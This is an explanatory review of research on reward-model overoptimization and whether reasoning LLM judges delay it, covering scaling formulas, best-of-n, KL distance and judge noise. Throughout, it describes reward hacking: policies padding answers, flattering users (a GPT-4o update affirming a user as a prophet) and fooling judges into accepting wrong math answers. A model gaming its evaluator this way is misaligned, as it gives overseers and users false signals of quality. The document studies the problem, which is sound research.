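# Whether More Evaluator Thinking Delays Reward-Model Overoptimization

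## What are proxy rewards, gold rewards and reasoning judges?

Reward-model overoptimization happens when developers train a language model to earn high scores from an automatic evaluator and, at some point, its answers start to get worse even though its scores keep rising. This happens because the evaluator only approximates what people want. Most of what researchers know about the effect comes from evaluators that return a single number immediately. Newer evaluators are language models themselves and can reason at length before they give a score. Few experiments have tested whether the extra reasoning delays or prevents the decline in quality, and the question remains open.

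### The training loop

A language model is first trained to continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a model with only this initial training gave the right name, then went on to write about Arizona senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

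Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of that further training. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions. Then they show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This last step repeats many times. The language model being trained is called the policy.

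The reward model learns only from comparisons. In the usual formulation, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The resulting scores have no natural unit or zero.

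Developers need such a stand-in because they couldn't pay people to read everything a policy writes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so the longest runs produced more than a million responses to score. But a stand-in has errors. The network may be unable to represent people's preferences fully or may fit its training sample too closely, and the paid labellers who judged the sample may not want what users want. The evaluator's score, which training pushes up, is therefore called a proxy reward.

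The gold reward is the score from whatever standard researchers treat as true quality, and the policy never trains on it. Careful human judgement is the obvious standard, but the measurements need so many labels that researchers usually use a strong model instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, then scored the policies optimized against those proxies. Liu, Yu and colleagues used the same design with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. This method is repeatable and cheaper than human labelling, but the gold model is only assumed to be correct. If it shares a mistake with the proxy, comparing their scores won't reveal it.

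### When the score and the quality part ways

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a call centre manager who wants satisfied customers might pay staff by the number of calls they close per hour. At first, staff cut dead time and learn where to find answers, so customers get help sooner. Once these easy improvements run out, staff can close more calls only by getting rid of callers whose problems are unsolved. Calls per hour keep rising while satisfaction drops.

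Something similar happens with text. People comparing two answers often prefer the fuller one, so a reward model may learn to associate length with quality. A policy trained on its scores might first improve its answers by adding missing explanations, then later add padding that doesn't improve them. Lambert lists flattery and long, confident-sounding answers among the common results. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it affirmed a user's claim to feel like both a god and a prophet. A policy can also learn to exploit quirks in the reward model, such as rare words that raise the score when repeated.

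Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. It is typically caused by reward hacking, in which a policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of improving. Both differ from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can get excellent proxy scores even on prompts it has never seen, because the proxy itself is flawed, so detecting the problem requires a different grader and not just new prompts.

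### Two ways to optimize, and a way to measure how far

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. After each batch of scored responses, the algorithm makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable, then draws a new batch from the altered policy. It decides which responses are better by comparing their scores with a baseline, which older methods train an additional large network to estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which instead draws several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the last response becomes more probable and the first less probable.

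Best-of-n optimizes without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. Raising n increases the optimization pressure and can also cause overoptimization, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the evaluator scores far too highly.

To plot quality against the amount of optimization, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or KL distance. Write π₀ for the original policy, π for the optimized one, x for a prompt and y for a response:

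KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

To compute the KL divergence, we sample responses from the optimized policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the original policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, so if every response the optimized policy writes is twice as likely as it was originally, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies can change the result. Gao and colleagues plot their curves against its square root, d.

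For best-of-n, the distance can be approximated as KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The log n term reflects that the best response the policy could write becomes n times as likely. The second term corrects for the winner of a finite draw usually being somewhat worse than that. Distance grows slowly with n, from 0.64 nats at 4 draws to about 6 at 1,000 and about 10 at 60,000. The formula is an upper bound on the true distance. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, which is a distance of 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The approximation is good when no single response is likely to turn up twice among the n draws, which is usually a safe assumption for paragraphs but not for one-word answers.

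KL distance also can't be compared directly between optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar amount of optimization, so a distance of five nats represents a different amount of pressure on the evaluator under each method.

### One response, three evaluators

Suppose a user asks a model, "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain?" and it responds, "Because the air is colder up there, so the water needs less heat. On top of Everest it boils at about 70 °C." The response is clear and the figure is about right, but the explanation is wrong. Water boils at a lower temperature there because the air pressure is lower. The scores below are invented, but real systems work the same way.

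A scalar reward model passes the prompt and the response through a network once. A final layer converts the network's internal state at the last word into a number, say 1.8. By the formula above, the model predicts that about 65% of people would choose this response over one with a score of 1.2. The model writes no text that anyone could check, and running it again on the same input gives the same score.

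A non-reasoning judge is a language model that is given a question, a response and a set of criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness, and is instructed to score the response with a whole number from 0 to 9. The score is the first thing it produces. The model assigns a probability to each possible score, for example 60% to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5. Liu and colleagues used the probability-weighted average, here 7.1, as the reward because it separates responses more finely than whole numbers do.

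A reasoning judge gets the same instructions but writes out its reasoning before it scores. It might write that the Everest figure is plausible but the stated cause is wrong, because boiling point depends on pressure, and give a 3. It could also accept the cold-air explanation in its reasoning and give an 8. The written steps give the judge a chance to catch the error before it gives a score.

The boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. Lambert reproduces a widely used judge prompt that requires a short explanation before the verdict, which is a modest form of reasoning, and some hybrid evaluators write a critique and then produce a scalar score. Some judges grade one response at a time, while others compare two and pick the better one. The evaluator in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two, and its developers also built a counterpart from the same base models and training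 data that gives its verdict without reasoning. Such pairs are valuable because a reasoning judge may beat an unrelated scalar model only because it is larger or was trained on better data.

### Three ways to spend a thinking budget

"More thinking" can mean several things, which may have different effects. The most direct is a longer chain of reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* set a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for the judge's reasoning, cut the reasoning off at that limit, and left a small allowance for the verdict. A judge with more tokens can recheck its earlier steps, but it can also use the extra tokens to elaborate on an early mistake.

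Another option is to run several chains on the same response and combine the scores. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had their judge write up to 32 critiques, each ending in scores from 1 to 10, and added up each response's scores, which ranks responses as an average would. The total is finer-grained than a single score, since eight chains can give totals from 8 to 80. Judges that choose between two responses can combine chains by majority vote. Combining chains reduces the effect of variation between them, but it doesn't remove an error that every chain makes. The method is of little use for scalar reward models, which return the same number every time they score the same response.

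Many current models also have an effort setting. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained these models to support low, medium and high reasoning levels, which a user selects with a keyword in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A higher level makes the chain of thought longer on average, but it is not a token limit, and the length still varies from case to case.

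Effort labels are not comparable between vendors either. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data tasks, found that "medium" and "high" work identically in some models. GPT-6 Astra improved at every step, from 33.3 at the lowest setting to 51.8 at the highest, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high. These scores measure doing tasks rather than judging them, but they are reason enough to record how many tokens a judge used as well as the name of the setting. In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, the low-, medium- and high-effort judges averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of thinking. The three judges were also trained separately, so they differed in more than the length of their reasoning.

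Developers usually compare judges by agreement, meaning how closely a judge's verdicts match the gold standard on a fixed set of responses. They measure it before any optimization, on responses that were not selected to fool the judge. Suppose a judge gives top marks to one bad response in every 200. This flaw barely lowers its agreement, yet a best-of-n search with 200 draws has a 63% chance of including at least one such response, and with 1,000 draws the chance is above 99%. Reinforcement learning can go further and train the policy to produce such responses regularly. In the 2026 experiments, reasoning and non-reasoning judges had similar agreement scores after training, and those scores did not accurately reflect how useful the judges were for training policies. So a longer-thinking judge that scores better on a fixed test may still have errors that are just as easy to find. Testing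 whether more thinking helps requires measuring gold reward as a policy is optimized against the judge, to see whether the peak comes later, is higher, or is never followed by a fall.

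## How does true quality change as a policy is optimized against a scalar reward model?

Some of the early evidence that true quality rises and then falls came from human judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained summarization policies against a reward model, let them move different distances from the starting model, and asked people which summaries they preferred. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

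Fitting a formula to a curve like this takes many data points, which Gao and colleagues could collect because they used a gold reward model in place of human judges. Most later work on overoptimization starts from the curves they measured.

### The 2022 experiment

OpenAI had trained the 6-billion-parameter gold model on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored both responses, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

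They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they scored one large pool of responses and calculated the average result over every possible subset of size n, which gives a much less noisy curve from the same samples than running a separate search for each n. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm at the time, and in most runs they added no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Afterwards they shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled them so that one unit was one standard deviation.

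One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 draws, it picked a response about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 draws, it picked a response about potholes. The gold model gave this response 0.55, slightly more than it gave the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Results for single prompts fluctuate like this, and the curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

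### The two formulas and their peaks

Write R for gold reward and d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their data well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are estimated from the data and differ between proxies and between the two methods. Roughly, α controls how steeply gold reward climbs at first, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down.

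The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results accurately. The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which is a known defect. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the researchers found that the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse.

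The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/2β, with height α²/4β.

(A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score. By the paper's own formula, it is the position of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd*.

In both cases the KL distance at the peak is d* squared. The table works through best-of-n with invented coefficients.

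| Proxy | α | β | KL at peak | n at peak | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| Smaller β | 1 | 0.16 | 9.8 nats | about 47,000 | 1.56 |
| Larger α | 1.25 | 0.2 | 9.8 nats | about 47,000 | 1.95 |

With the original proxy, four draws raise gold reward to 0.67, more than half of its peak of 1.25 at 1,400 draws. Increasing the number of draws to 60,000 lowers gold reward only to 1.16. The whole gain would disappear at a distance of 25 nats, but reaching that distance would take about 200 billion draws. Best-of-n can therefore locate a peak like this one but show only the beginning of the decline.

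Cutting β by a fifth moves the peak to the same place as raising α by a quarter, but the peak heights differ. Telling which coefficient changed therefore requires recording the peak's height as well as its location.

Under reinforcement learning, the peak's position is much more sensitive to α and β, because α/β is in an exponent. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are again invented values, the peak is at 20 nats and has a height of 1.79. If β falls by a fifth, the peak moves to 70 nats and its height rises to 2.68. A small error in estimating β therefore also produces a large error in the peak's estimated position.

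### What changed the curve

Proxy size had the clearest effect. With the policy and the amount of training data held fixed, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, so that only β varied with size. By the formulas above, true quality then peaks later and higher with larger proxies. So at least one way of improving a scalar reward model, making it larger, delays overoptimization.

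More training data helped as well, though the coefficients changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons substantially improved the result, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect.

The researchers also suspected that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it were true in general, a fixed test set would be enough to predict how a proxy behaves under optimization. However, all of their proxies shared one architecture and one source of labels. The 2026 experiments with judges are a reason not to extend the idea beyond that setting, because agreement was a poor guide to usefulness in them.

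Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Going by these results, the position of the peak depends mostly on the evaluator and the optimization method, but they tested only two policy sizes.

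Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to KL distance, to keep the policy close to where it started. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but did not change the gold reward. It had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early. In a discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues said they were less confident in this result than in the others because it was sensitive to the training settings.

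They also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose developers split a run into k equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the stages' distances add up, the final gold reward should be higher by βd log k. This can't hold for very large k, since the formula must fail over very short distances.

### Why KL distance can't rank optimizers

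True quality took more KL distance to peak, and then to decline, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting policy already produces, whereas each reinforcement learning update builds on the previous one. Without a KL penalty, the distance in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues give two further reasons not to compare methods by KL distance. A policy can drift in ways that increase the distance without affecting either reward. A small, well-targeted shift can also change its behaviour a great deal. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between them and later reached a higher peak gold reward.

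*Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI blog post from April 2022, gives a rule of thumb that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL distance of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The figure doesn't carry over to other methods because, as the post notes, "not all nats are equal". KL distance worked well as a scale within one method, so a comparison between two evaluators should use the same optimizer for both.

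### What the experiment left out

None of the proxies could think for longer, because a scalar reward model has no setting that makes it use more computation on a hard case. The closest substitute in the study was varying the proxies' size, since a 3-billion-parameter network does about a thousand times as much arithmetic per word as a 3-million-parameter one. But a larger network can also store more knowledge and fit its training data better, so the size results don't isolate the effect of extra computation. The study has no data on changing the thinking budget while keeping the network's weights fixed.

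The gold model is another limitation. Gao and colleagues note in the published version that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The method also doesn't measure any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Later studies that copied the design kept the gold model far larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) paired a gold model of 7 billion parameters with proxies of 70 million and 160 million. A size difference this large is easy to arrange with small scalar proxies, but much harder when the proxy is itself a capable reasoning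 model.

### The same shape without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. They make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, so the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward. One might expect no overoptimization, since there is no separate proxy to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven settings for how far the policy could move from the starting model. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset. As the KL distance from the starting model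 grew, win rates rose and then fell. When the policy had the most freedom to move, it often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula. So the hump is a robust finding, but these data aren't enough to determine which formula is right, and the formulas diverge beyond the measured range.

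The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. In a direct alignment algorithm, the policy is also its own evaluator, so enlarging one enlarges the other. This result therefore need not conflict with the weak effect of policy size found in 2022. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the win rate and how accurately a model's implicit reward picked out the preferred response.

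They attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between the first and second. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two responses fits the data as well as possible, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which nobody has rated. With real text, almost every possible response is unrated, like the third one.

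### Where the formulas might come from

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas because they fitted. A partial explanation for the best-of-n shape came in October 2026 from Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They start with a fixed set of responses and gradually shift probability towards those with high proxy scores. For small shifts, they prove that the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

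A√KL + B·KL

This is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A, the initial slope, equals √2 times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings before any optimization, times the standard deviation of the ratings. B corrects for what happens as probability concentrates on high-scoring responses. The correlation doesn't determine B, so two proxies with the same correlation can produce different curves.

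The result applies only near the start of optimization. Choi and colleagues tested their predictions up to 0.1 nats, whereas the first peak in the worked example is at 6.25 nats. They state that a negative B means the gains are beginning to level off, not that quality will eventually fall.

Gold reward does not always rise and then fall when a policy is optimized against a flawed proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n selection always picks the best one. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which identifies conditions under which gold reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls first and then recovers. Researchers testing a new kind of evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that gold reward will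 peak and then decline.

### How far a given amount of data can go

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the training data contain M comparisons, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The policy may move at most K nats. They prove that its average gain in gold reward can't exceed

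σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits. Moving the policy K nats improves quality about as much as picking the best of e^K random draws, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The first limit is therefore about σ√(2K), however good the evaluator is. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data carry no information about the rest. The policy can't do better than finding the best of those 2pM.

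Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. The safe distance grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons extend it by only 2.3 nats.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and scalar proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the height of the peak closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), while growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). Plain log M fitted too well (0.990) to be distinguished from the square root. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels were free of noise.

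These fits describe the height of the peak. The advice about how far to optimize comes from the theorem, which gives an upper bound on gold reward but doesn't derive the fall after the peak. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the benefit of more data includes the benefit of more varied prompts.

The proxies again scored responses without reasoning. They were built on Qwen3, which can reason before answering, but the researchers formatted the inputs with thinking disabled. Their second limit also assumes that the evaluator learns about quality only from the M comparisons. That is doubtful for a pretrained network, and more so for a judge that can work through a response unlike any in its training data and find the mistake. Extra thinking might therefore get past the limit set by the data, but not the limit of σ√(2K), which in this model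 holds even for a perfect evaluator.

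## What would count as a delay?

Suppose a developer replaces a quick judge with one that thinks for longer, and gold reward now peaks at training step 900 instead of step 450. The step count alone doesn't show whether the new judge made the policy better or only made training take twice as long to reach the same result.

### Where the peak is, how high it is, and what follows

Researchers save checkpoints of the policy during training and measure the gold reward of each one on held-out prompts. The peak is the checkpoint with the highest gold reward. Its position can mean any of four numbers:

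- **Steps:** how many updates the policy had received.
- **KL distance:** how far the policy had moved from its starting distribution, in nats.
- **Proxy reward:** the average score that the judge gave the checkpoint's responses.
- **Compute:** the total computation that the policy and the judge had used by then.

The height of the peak is the gold reward at the peak minus the gold reward of the starting policy. The fall is how much of this gain is lost by a stated later point, such as twice the value of d at the peak.

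Under the formulas for scalar reward models, the peak determines how fast quality declines afterwards, so two evaluators with the same peak can't differ in their decline. At x times the peak's d, best-of-n keeps a fraction x(2 − x) of the peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps x(1 − log x). At x = 2, best-of-n has lost the whole gain and reinforcement learning has lost 39% of it. Judges may not follow these formulas, so researchers have to measure the decline separately for them.

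### Pace and shape

The table extends the earlier reinforcement learning example, with α = 1, to three invented judges. Judges A and B have β = 0.4, and judge C has β = 0.32. d grows by 1 every 100 steps under A and C, and half as fast under B.

| Judge | Step at peak | KL at peak | Height of peak | Gain left at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 448 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 0.07 |
| B | 896 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 1.70 |
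| C | 837 | 70 nats | 2.68 | 2.46 |

Judge B has the latest peak in steps, but its curve of gold reward against KL distance is identical to A's, so the developer gets more time before the peak but no better policy. Judge C changes the curve, and the policy reaches a higher peak gold reward than it does under A. The last column shows that comparing runs of equal length can be misleading. At step 1,200, B looks far more robust than A, but only because its policy has reached a smaller KL distance.

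Accounting for compute can change the ranking again. Reasoning judges can use at least as much compute as the policy they train, and Liu and colleagues gave the judge and the policy the same number of GPUs. Suppose each training step uses one unit of compute, scoring with A uses almost none, and reasoning by C uses another unit per step. With 448 units, the developer can reach A's peak gain of 1.79 or train for 224 steps under C and gain 1.66. C overtakes A's peak at about 512 units.

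Real experiments also show differences in pace. Gao and colleagues tested two policies that peaked at almost the same KL distance, but the larger one moved more slowly, so it took more steps to peak. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against judges of different sizes. In the first stage, policies needed about 3 to 4.5 times as many steps to exploit a 7-billion-parameter judge as a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but only about 2.5 times the KL distance. Part of the apparent delay therefore came from policies moving more slowly against the larger judge.

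This matters for the 2026 study of reasoning judges because Liu and colleagues plotted their results against training steps. Policies trained against their low-effort judge also reached high proxy rewards sooner than those trained against the medium-effort judge, so at least some of the difference in timing between the judges could reflect how quickly the policies gained proxy reward.

KL distance is also an imperfect scale. If one judge causes more drift that affects neither reward, its peak will come at a larger KL distance without being any higher. A higher peak is better evidence of an improved judge than a later one, because neither slow learning nor drift can raise the peak by itself.

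Measuring by proxy reward avoids the problem of drift, but two judges may use the same scale differently, so a 7 from a lenient judge can mean less than a 6 from a strict one. Training settings also matter, because a KL penalty that raises only proxy reward, as in the 2022 experiments, would make the peak appear later on a proxy scale.

### Scores with a ceiling

The scalar proxies in 2022 had no maximum score, and their rewards eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Rewards from a judge that scores from 0 to 9 can't grow past 9. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received a 9, and those trained against reasoning judges came close.

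The ceiling is a problem for GRPO, which compares each response with its group's average. If all eight responses to a prompt get a 9, there is no difference to learn from. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that the same is true of identical scores at any level. If the judge's score is only one part of the reward and is constant within a group, only the other parts affect the ranking. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score with whether a solution works when executed.

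Nearly equal scores cause a different problem. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 8.96, 8.98, 8.98 and 9.00 produce the same updates as scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7. A gap of 0.02 points, which may be noise, counts as much as a gap of two points. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved quality when rewards were noisy.

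Near the ceiling, a policy may stop changing or drift without direction. In either case, gold reward could level off because the judge no longer provides a useful signal, and a plot against training steps would make the judge look robust. Plotting KL distance and the spread of scores within groups would help identify the cause.

Judges that reason can still give many outputs the top score. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2026) tested two reasoning models as graders of translations on seven test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to 28–64% of translations, depending on the test set, when it graded each one alone, and to 22–40% when it compared all the candidates for a sentence together. For DeepSeek-R1, comparison lowered the range from 19–47% to 3–13%. During policy training, rewards from a judge that graded each translation alone also approached the maximum early, while rewards from one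 that compared them rose more gradually.

Proxy reward is harder to use as a scale, however, when the judge compares responses. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against judges that compared pairs of responses, and rewarded each response by its win rate against the others in its group. The average win rate within a group stays the same no matter how good the policy becomes, so they had to measure progress by comparing the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

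### Scores that vary from call to call

A judge that samples its reasoning may score the same response differently each time, unlike a scalar reward model. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each on pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases. Its reliability was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much higher values on the same benchmark, from 0.92 to 0.99 across 14 judges.

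In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated runs came from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. An experiment on thinking budgets should therefore measure its judges' noise at the temperature it uses in training.

In GRPO, noise can make a better-than-average response score below its group's average, so that training discourages it. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates how often this happens when the errors are independent and normally distributed. In a large group, a response whose true quality is one standard deviation above the group's average gets an update in the right direction about 84% of the time if the noise is as large as the true spread in quality, and 69% if the noise is twice as large.

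Random errors like these mostly slow learning down. Splitting a thinking budget across several chains could therefore make the policy learn faster and reach its peak gold reward after fewer training steps, even if the curve of gold reward against KL stays the same. The policy would also learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors sooner.

### When there is no peak to move

Some judges never produce the initial rise. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, and average accuracy on held-out problems never improved by more than 0.04. Meanwhile, the judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers. A 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%.

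The largest gain in these runs was 0.037, at step 40. This is probably noise, because the standard error of a single measurement was about 0.035 and each run had 20 to 25 measurements. Software would still report a peak for these runs, since every set of measurements has a highest value, but comparing the positions of such peaks between judges would be meaningless.

Wang instead measured how far the judge had been fooled. Before training, he set a threshold score for each combination so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that reach this threshold. The fooled fraction, h, compares it with its starting value, FPR₀:

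h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

h is the fraction by which the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers has fallen since the start of training. If a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers at first and 40% later, h is 0.5. It starts at 0 and reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

Two measures follow from h:

- **Onset** is the first step at which h reaches a chosen level, either 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows.
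- **Plateau** is the average of h late in training, here over steps 101 to 150.

Like the position of a peak, onset can be expressed in KL distance or in steps, but it also depends on the height of the plateau. Suppose h approaches its plateau exponentially, covering about 63% of the distance in the first 50 steps. It then reaches 0.3 after 20 steps if the plateau is 0.9, but after 69 steps if the plateau is 0.4, even though the relative pace is the same.

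If the plateau is below the chosen level, onset may never occur. The 0.5 level was just above the plateau of Wang's strongest judge, and three of that judge's four runs with the smaller policy ended before reaching that level. For those runs, we know only that onset would have come after step 150 or 250. Researchers should report the plateau alongside onset and check more than one level.

Both measures require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Math problems have reference answers, but for essays or advice, researchers would have to choose a gold score below which a response counts as bad.

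### Which measure answers which question

A developer deciding when to stop training needs the position of the peak. Steps are enough if the judge, the optimizer and the settings stay the same, while KL distance is a better guide if the learning rate changes. Onset is a poor substitute. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs against judges, h reached 0.3 before accuracy on the answers sampled during training had peaked. (Where he checked, most of that rise in accuracy came from the policy giving its preferred answer more consistently, and not from learning to solve new problems.)

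A developer who wants to know how good the policy can get needs the highest gold reward reached with each judge, measured at that judge's best checkpoint. If the budget is limited, the fair comparison is the highest gold reward reached with each judge for the same total compute.

A single score for the whole curve makes evaluators easy to rank. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to proxy and gold reward under best-of-n, then divided the area between the curves by the area under the gold curve. Across 14 reward models for mathematics, this score predicted the results of reinforcement learning fairly well (r² above 0.7). However, it measures the gap between the rewards, which can be large before quality starts to fall. The study stopped at 1,024 draws, or 5.93 nats. With the "original" proxy in the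 earlier best-of-n example, gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, so that proxy could score badly while gold reward was still rising.

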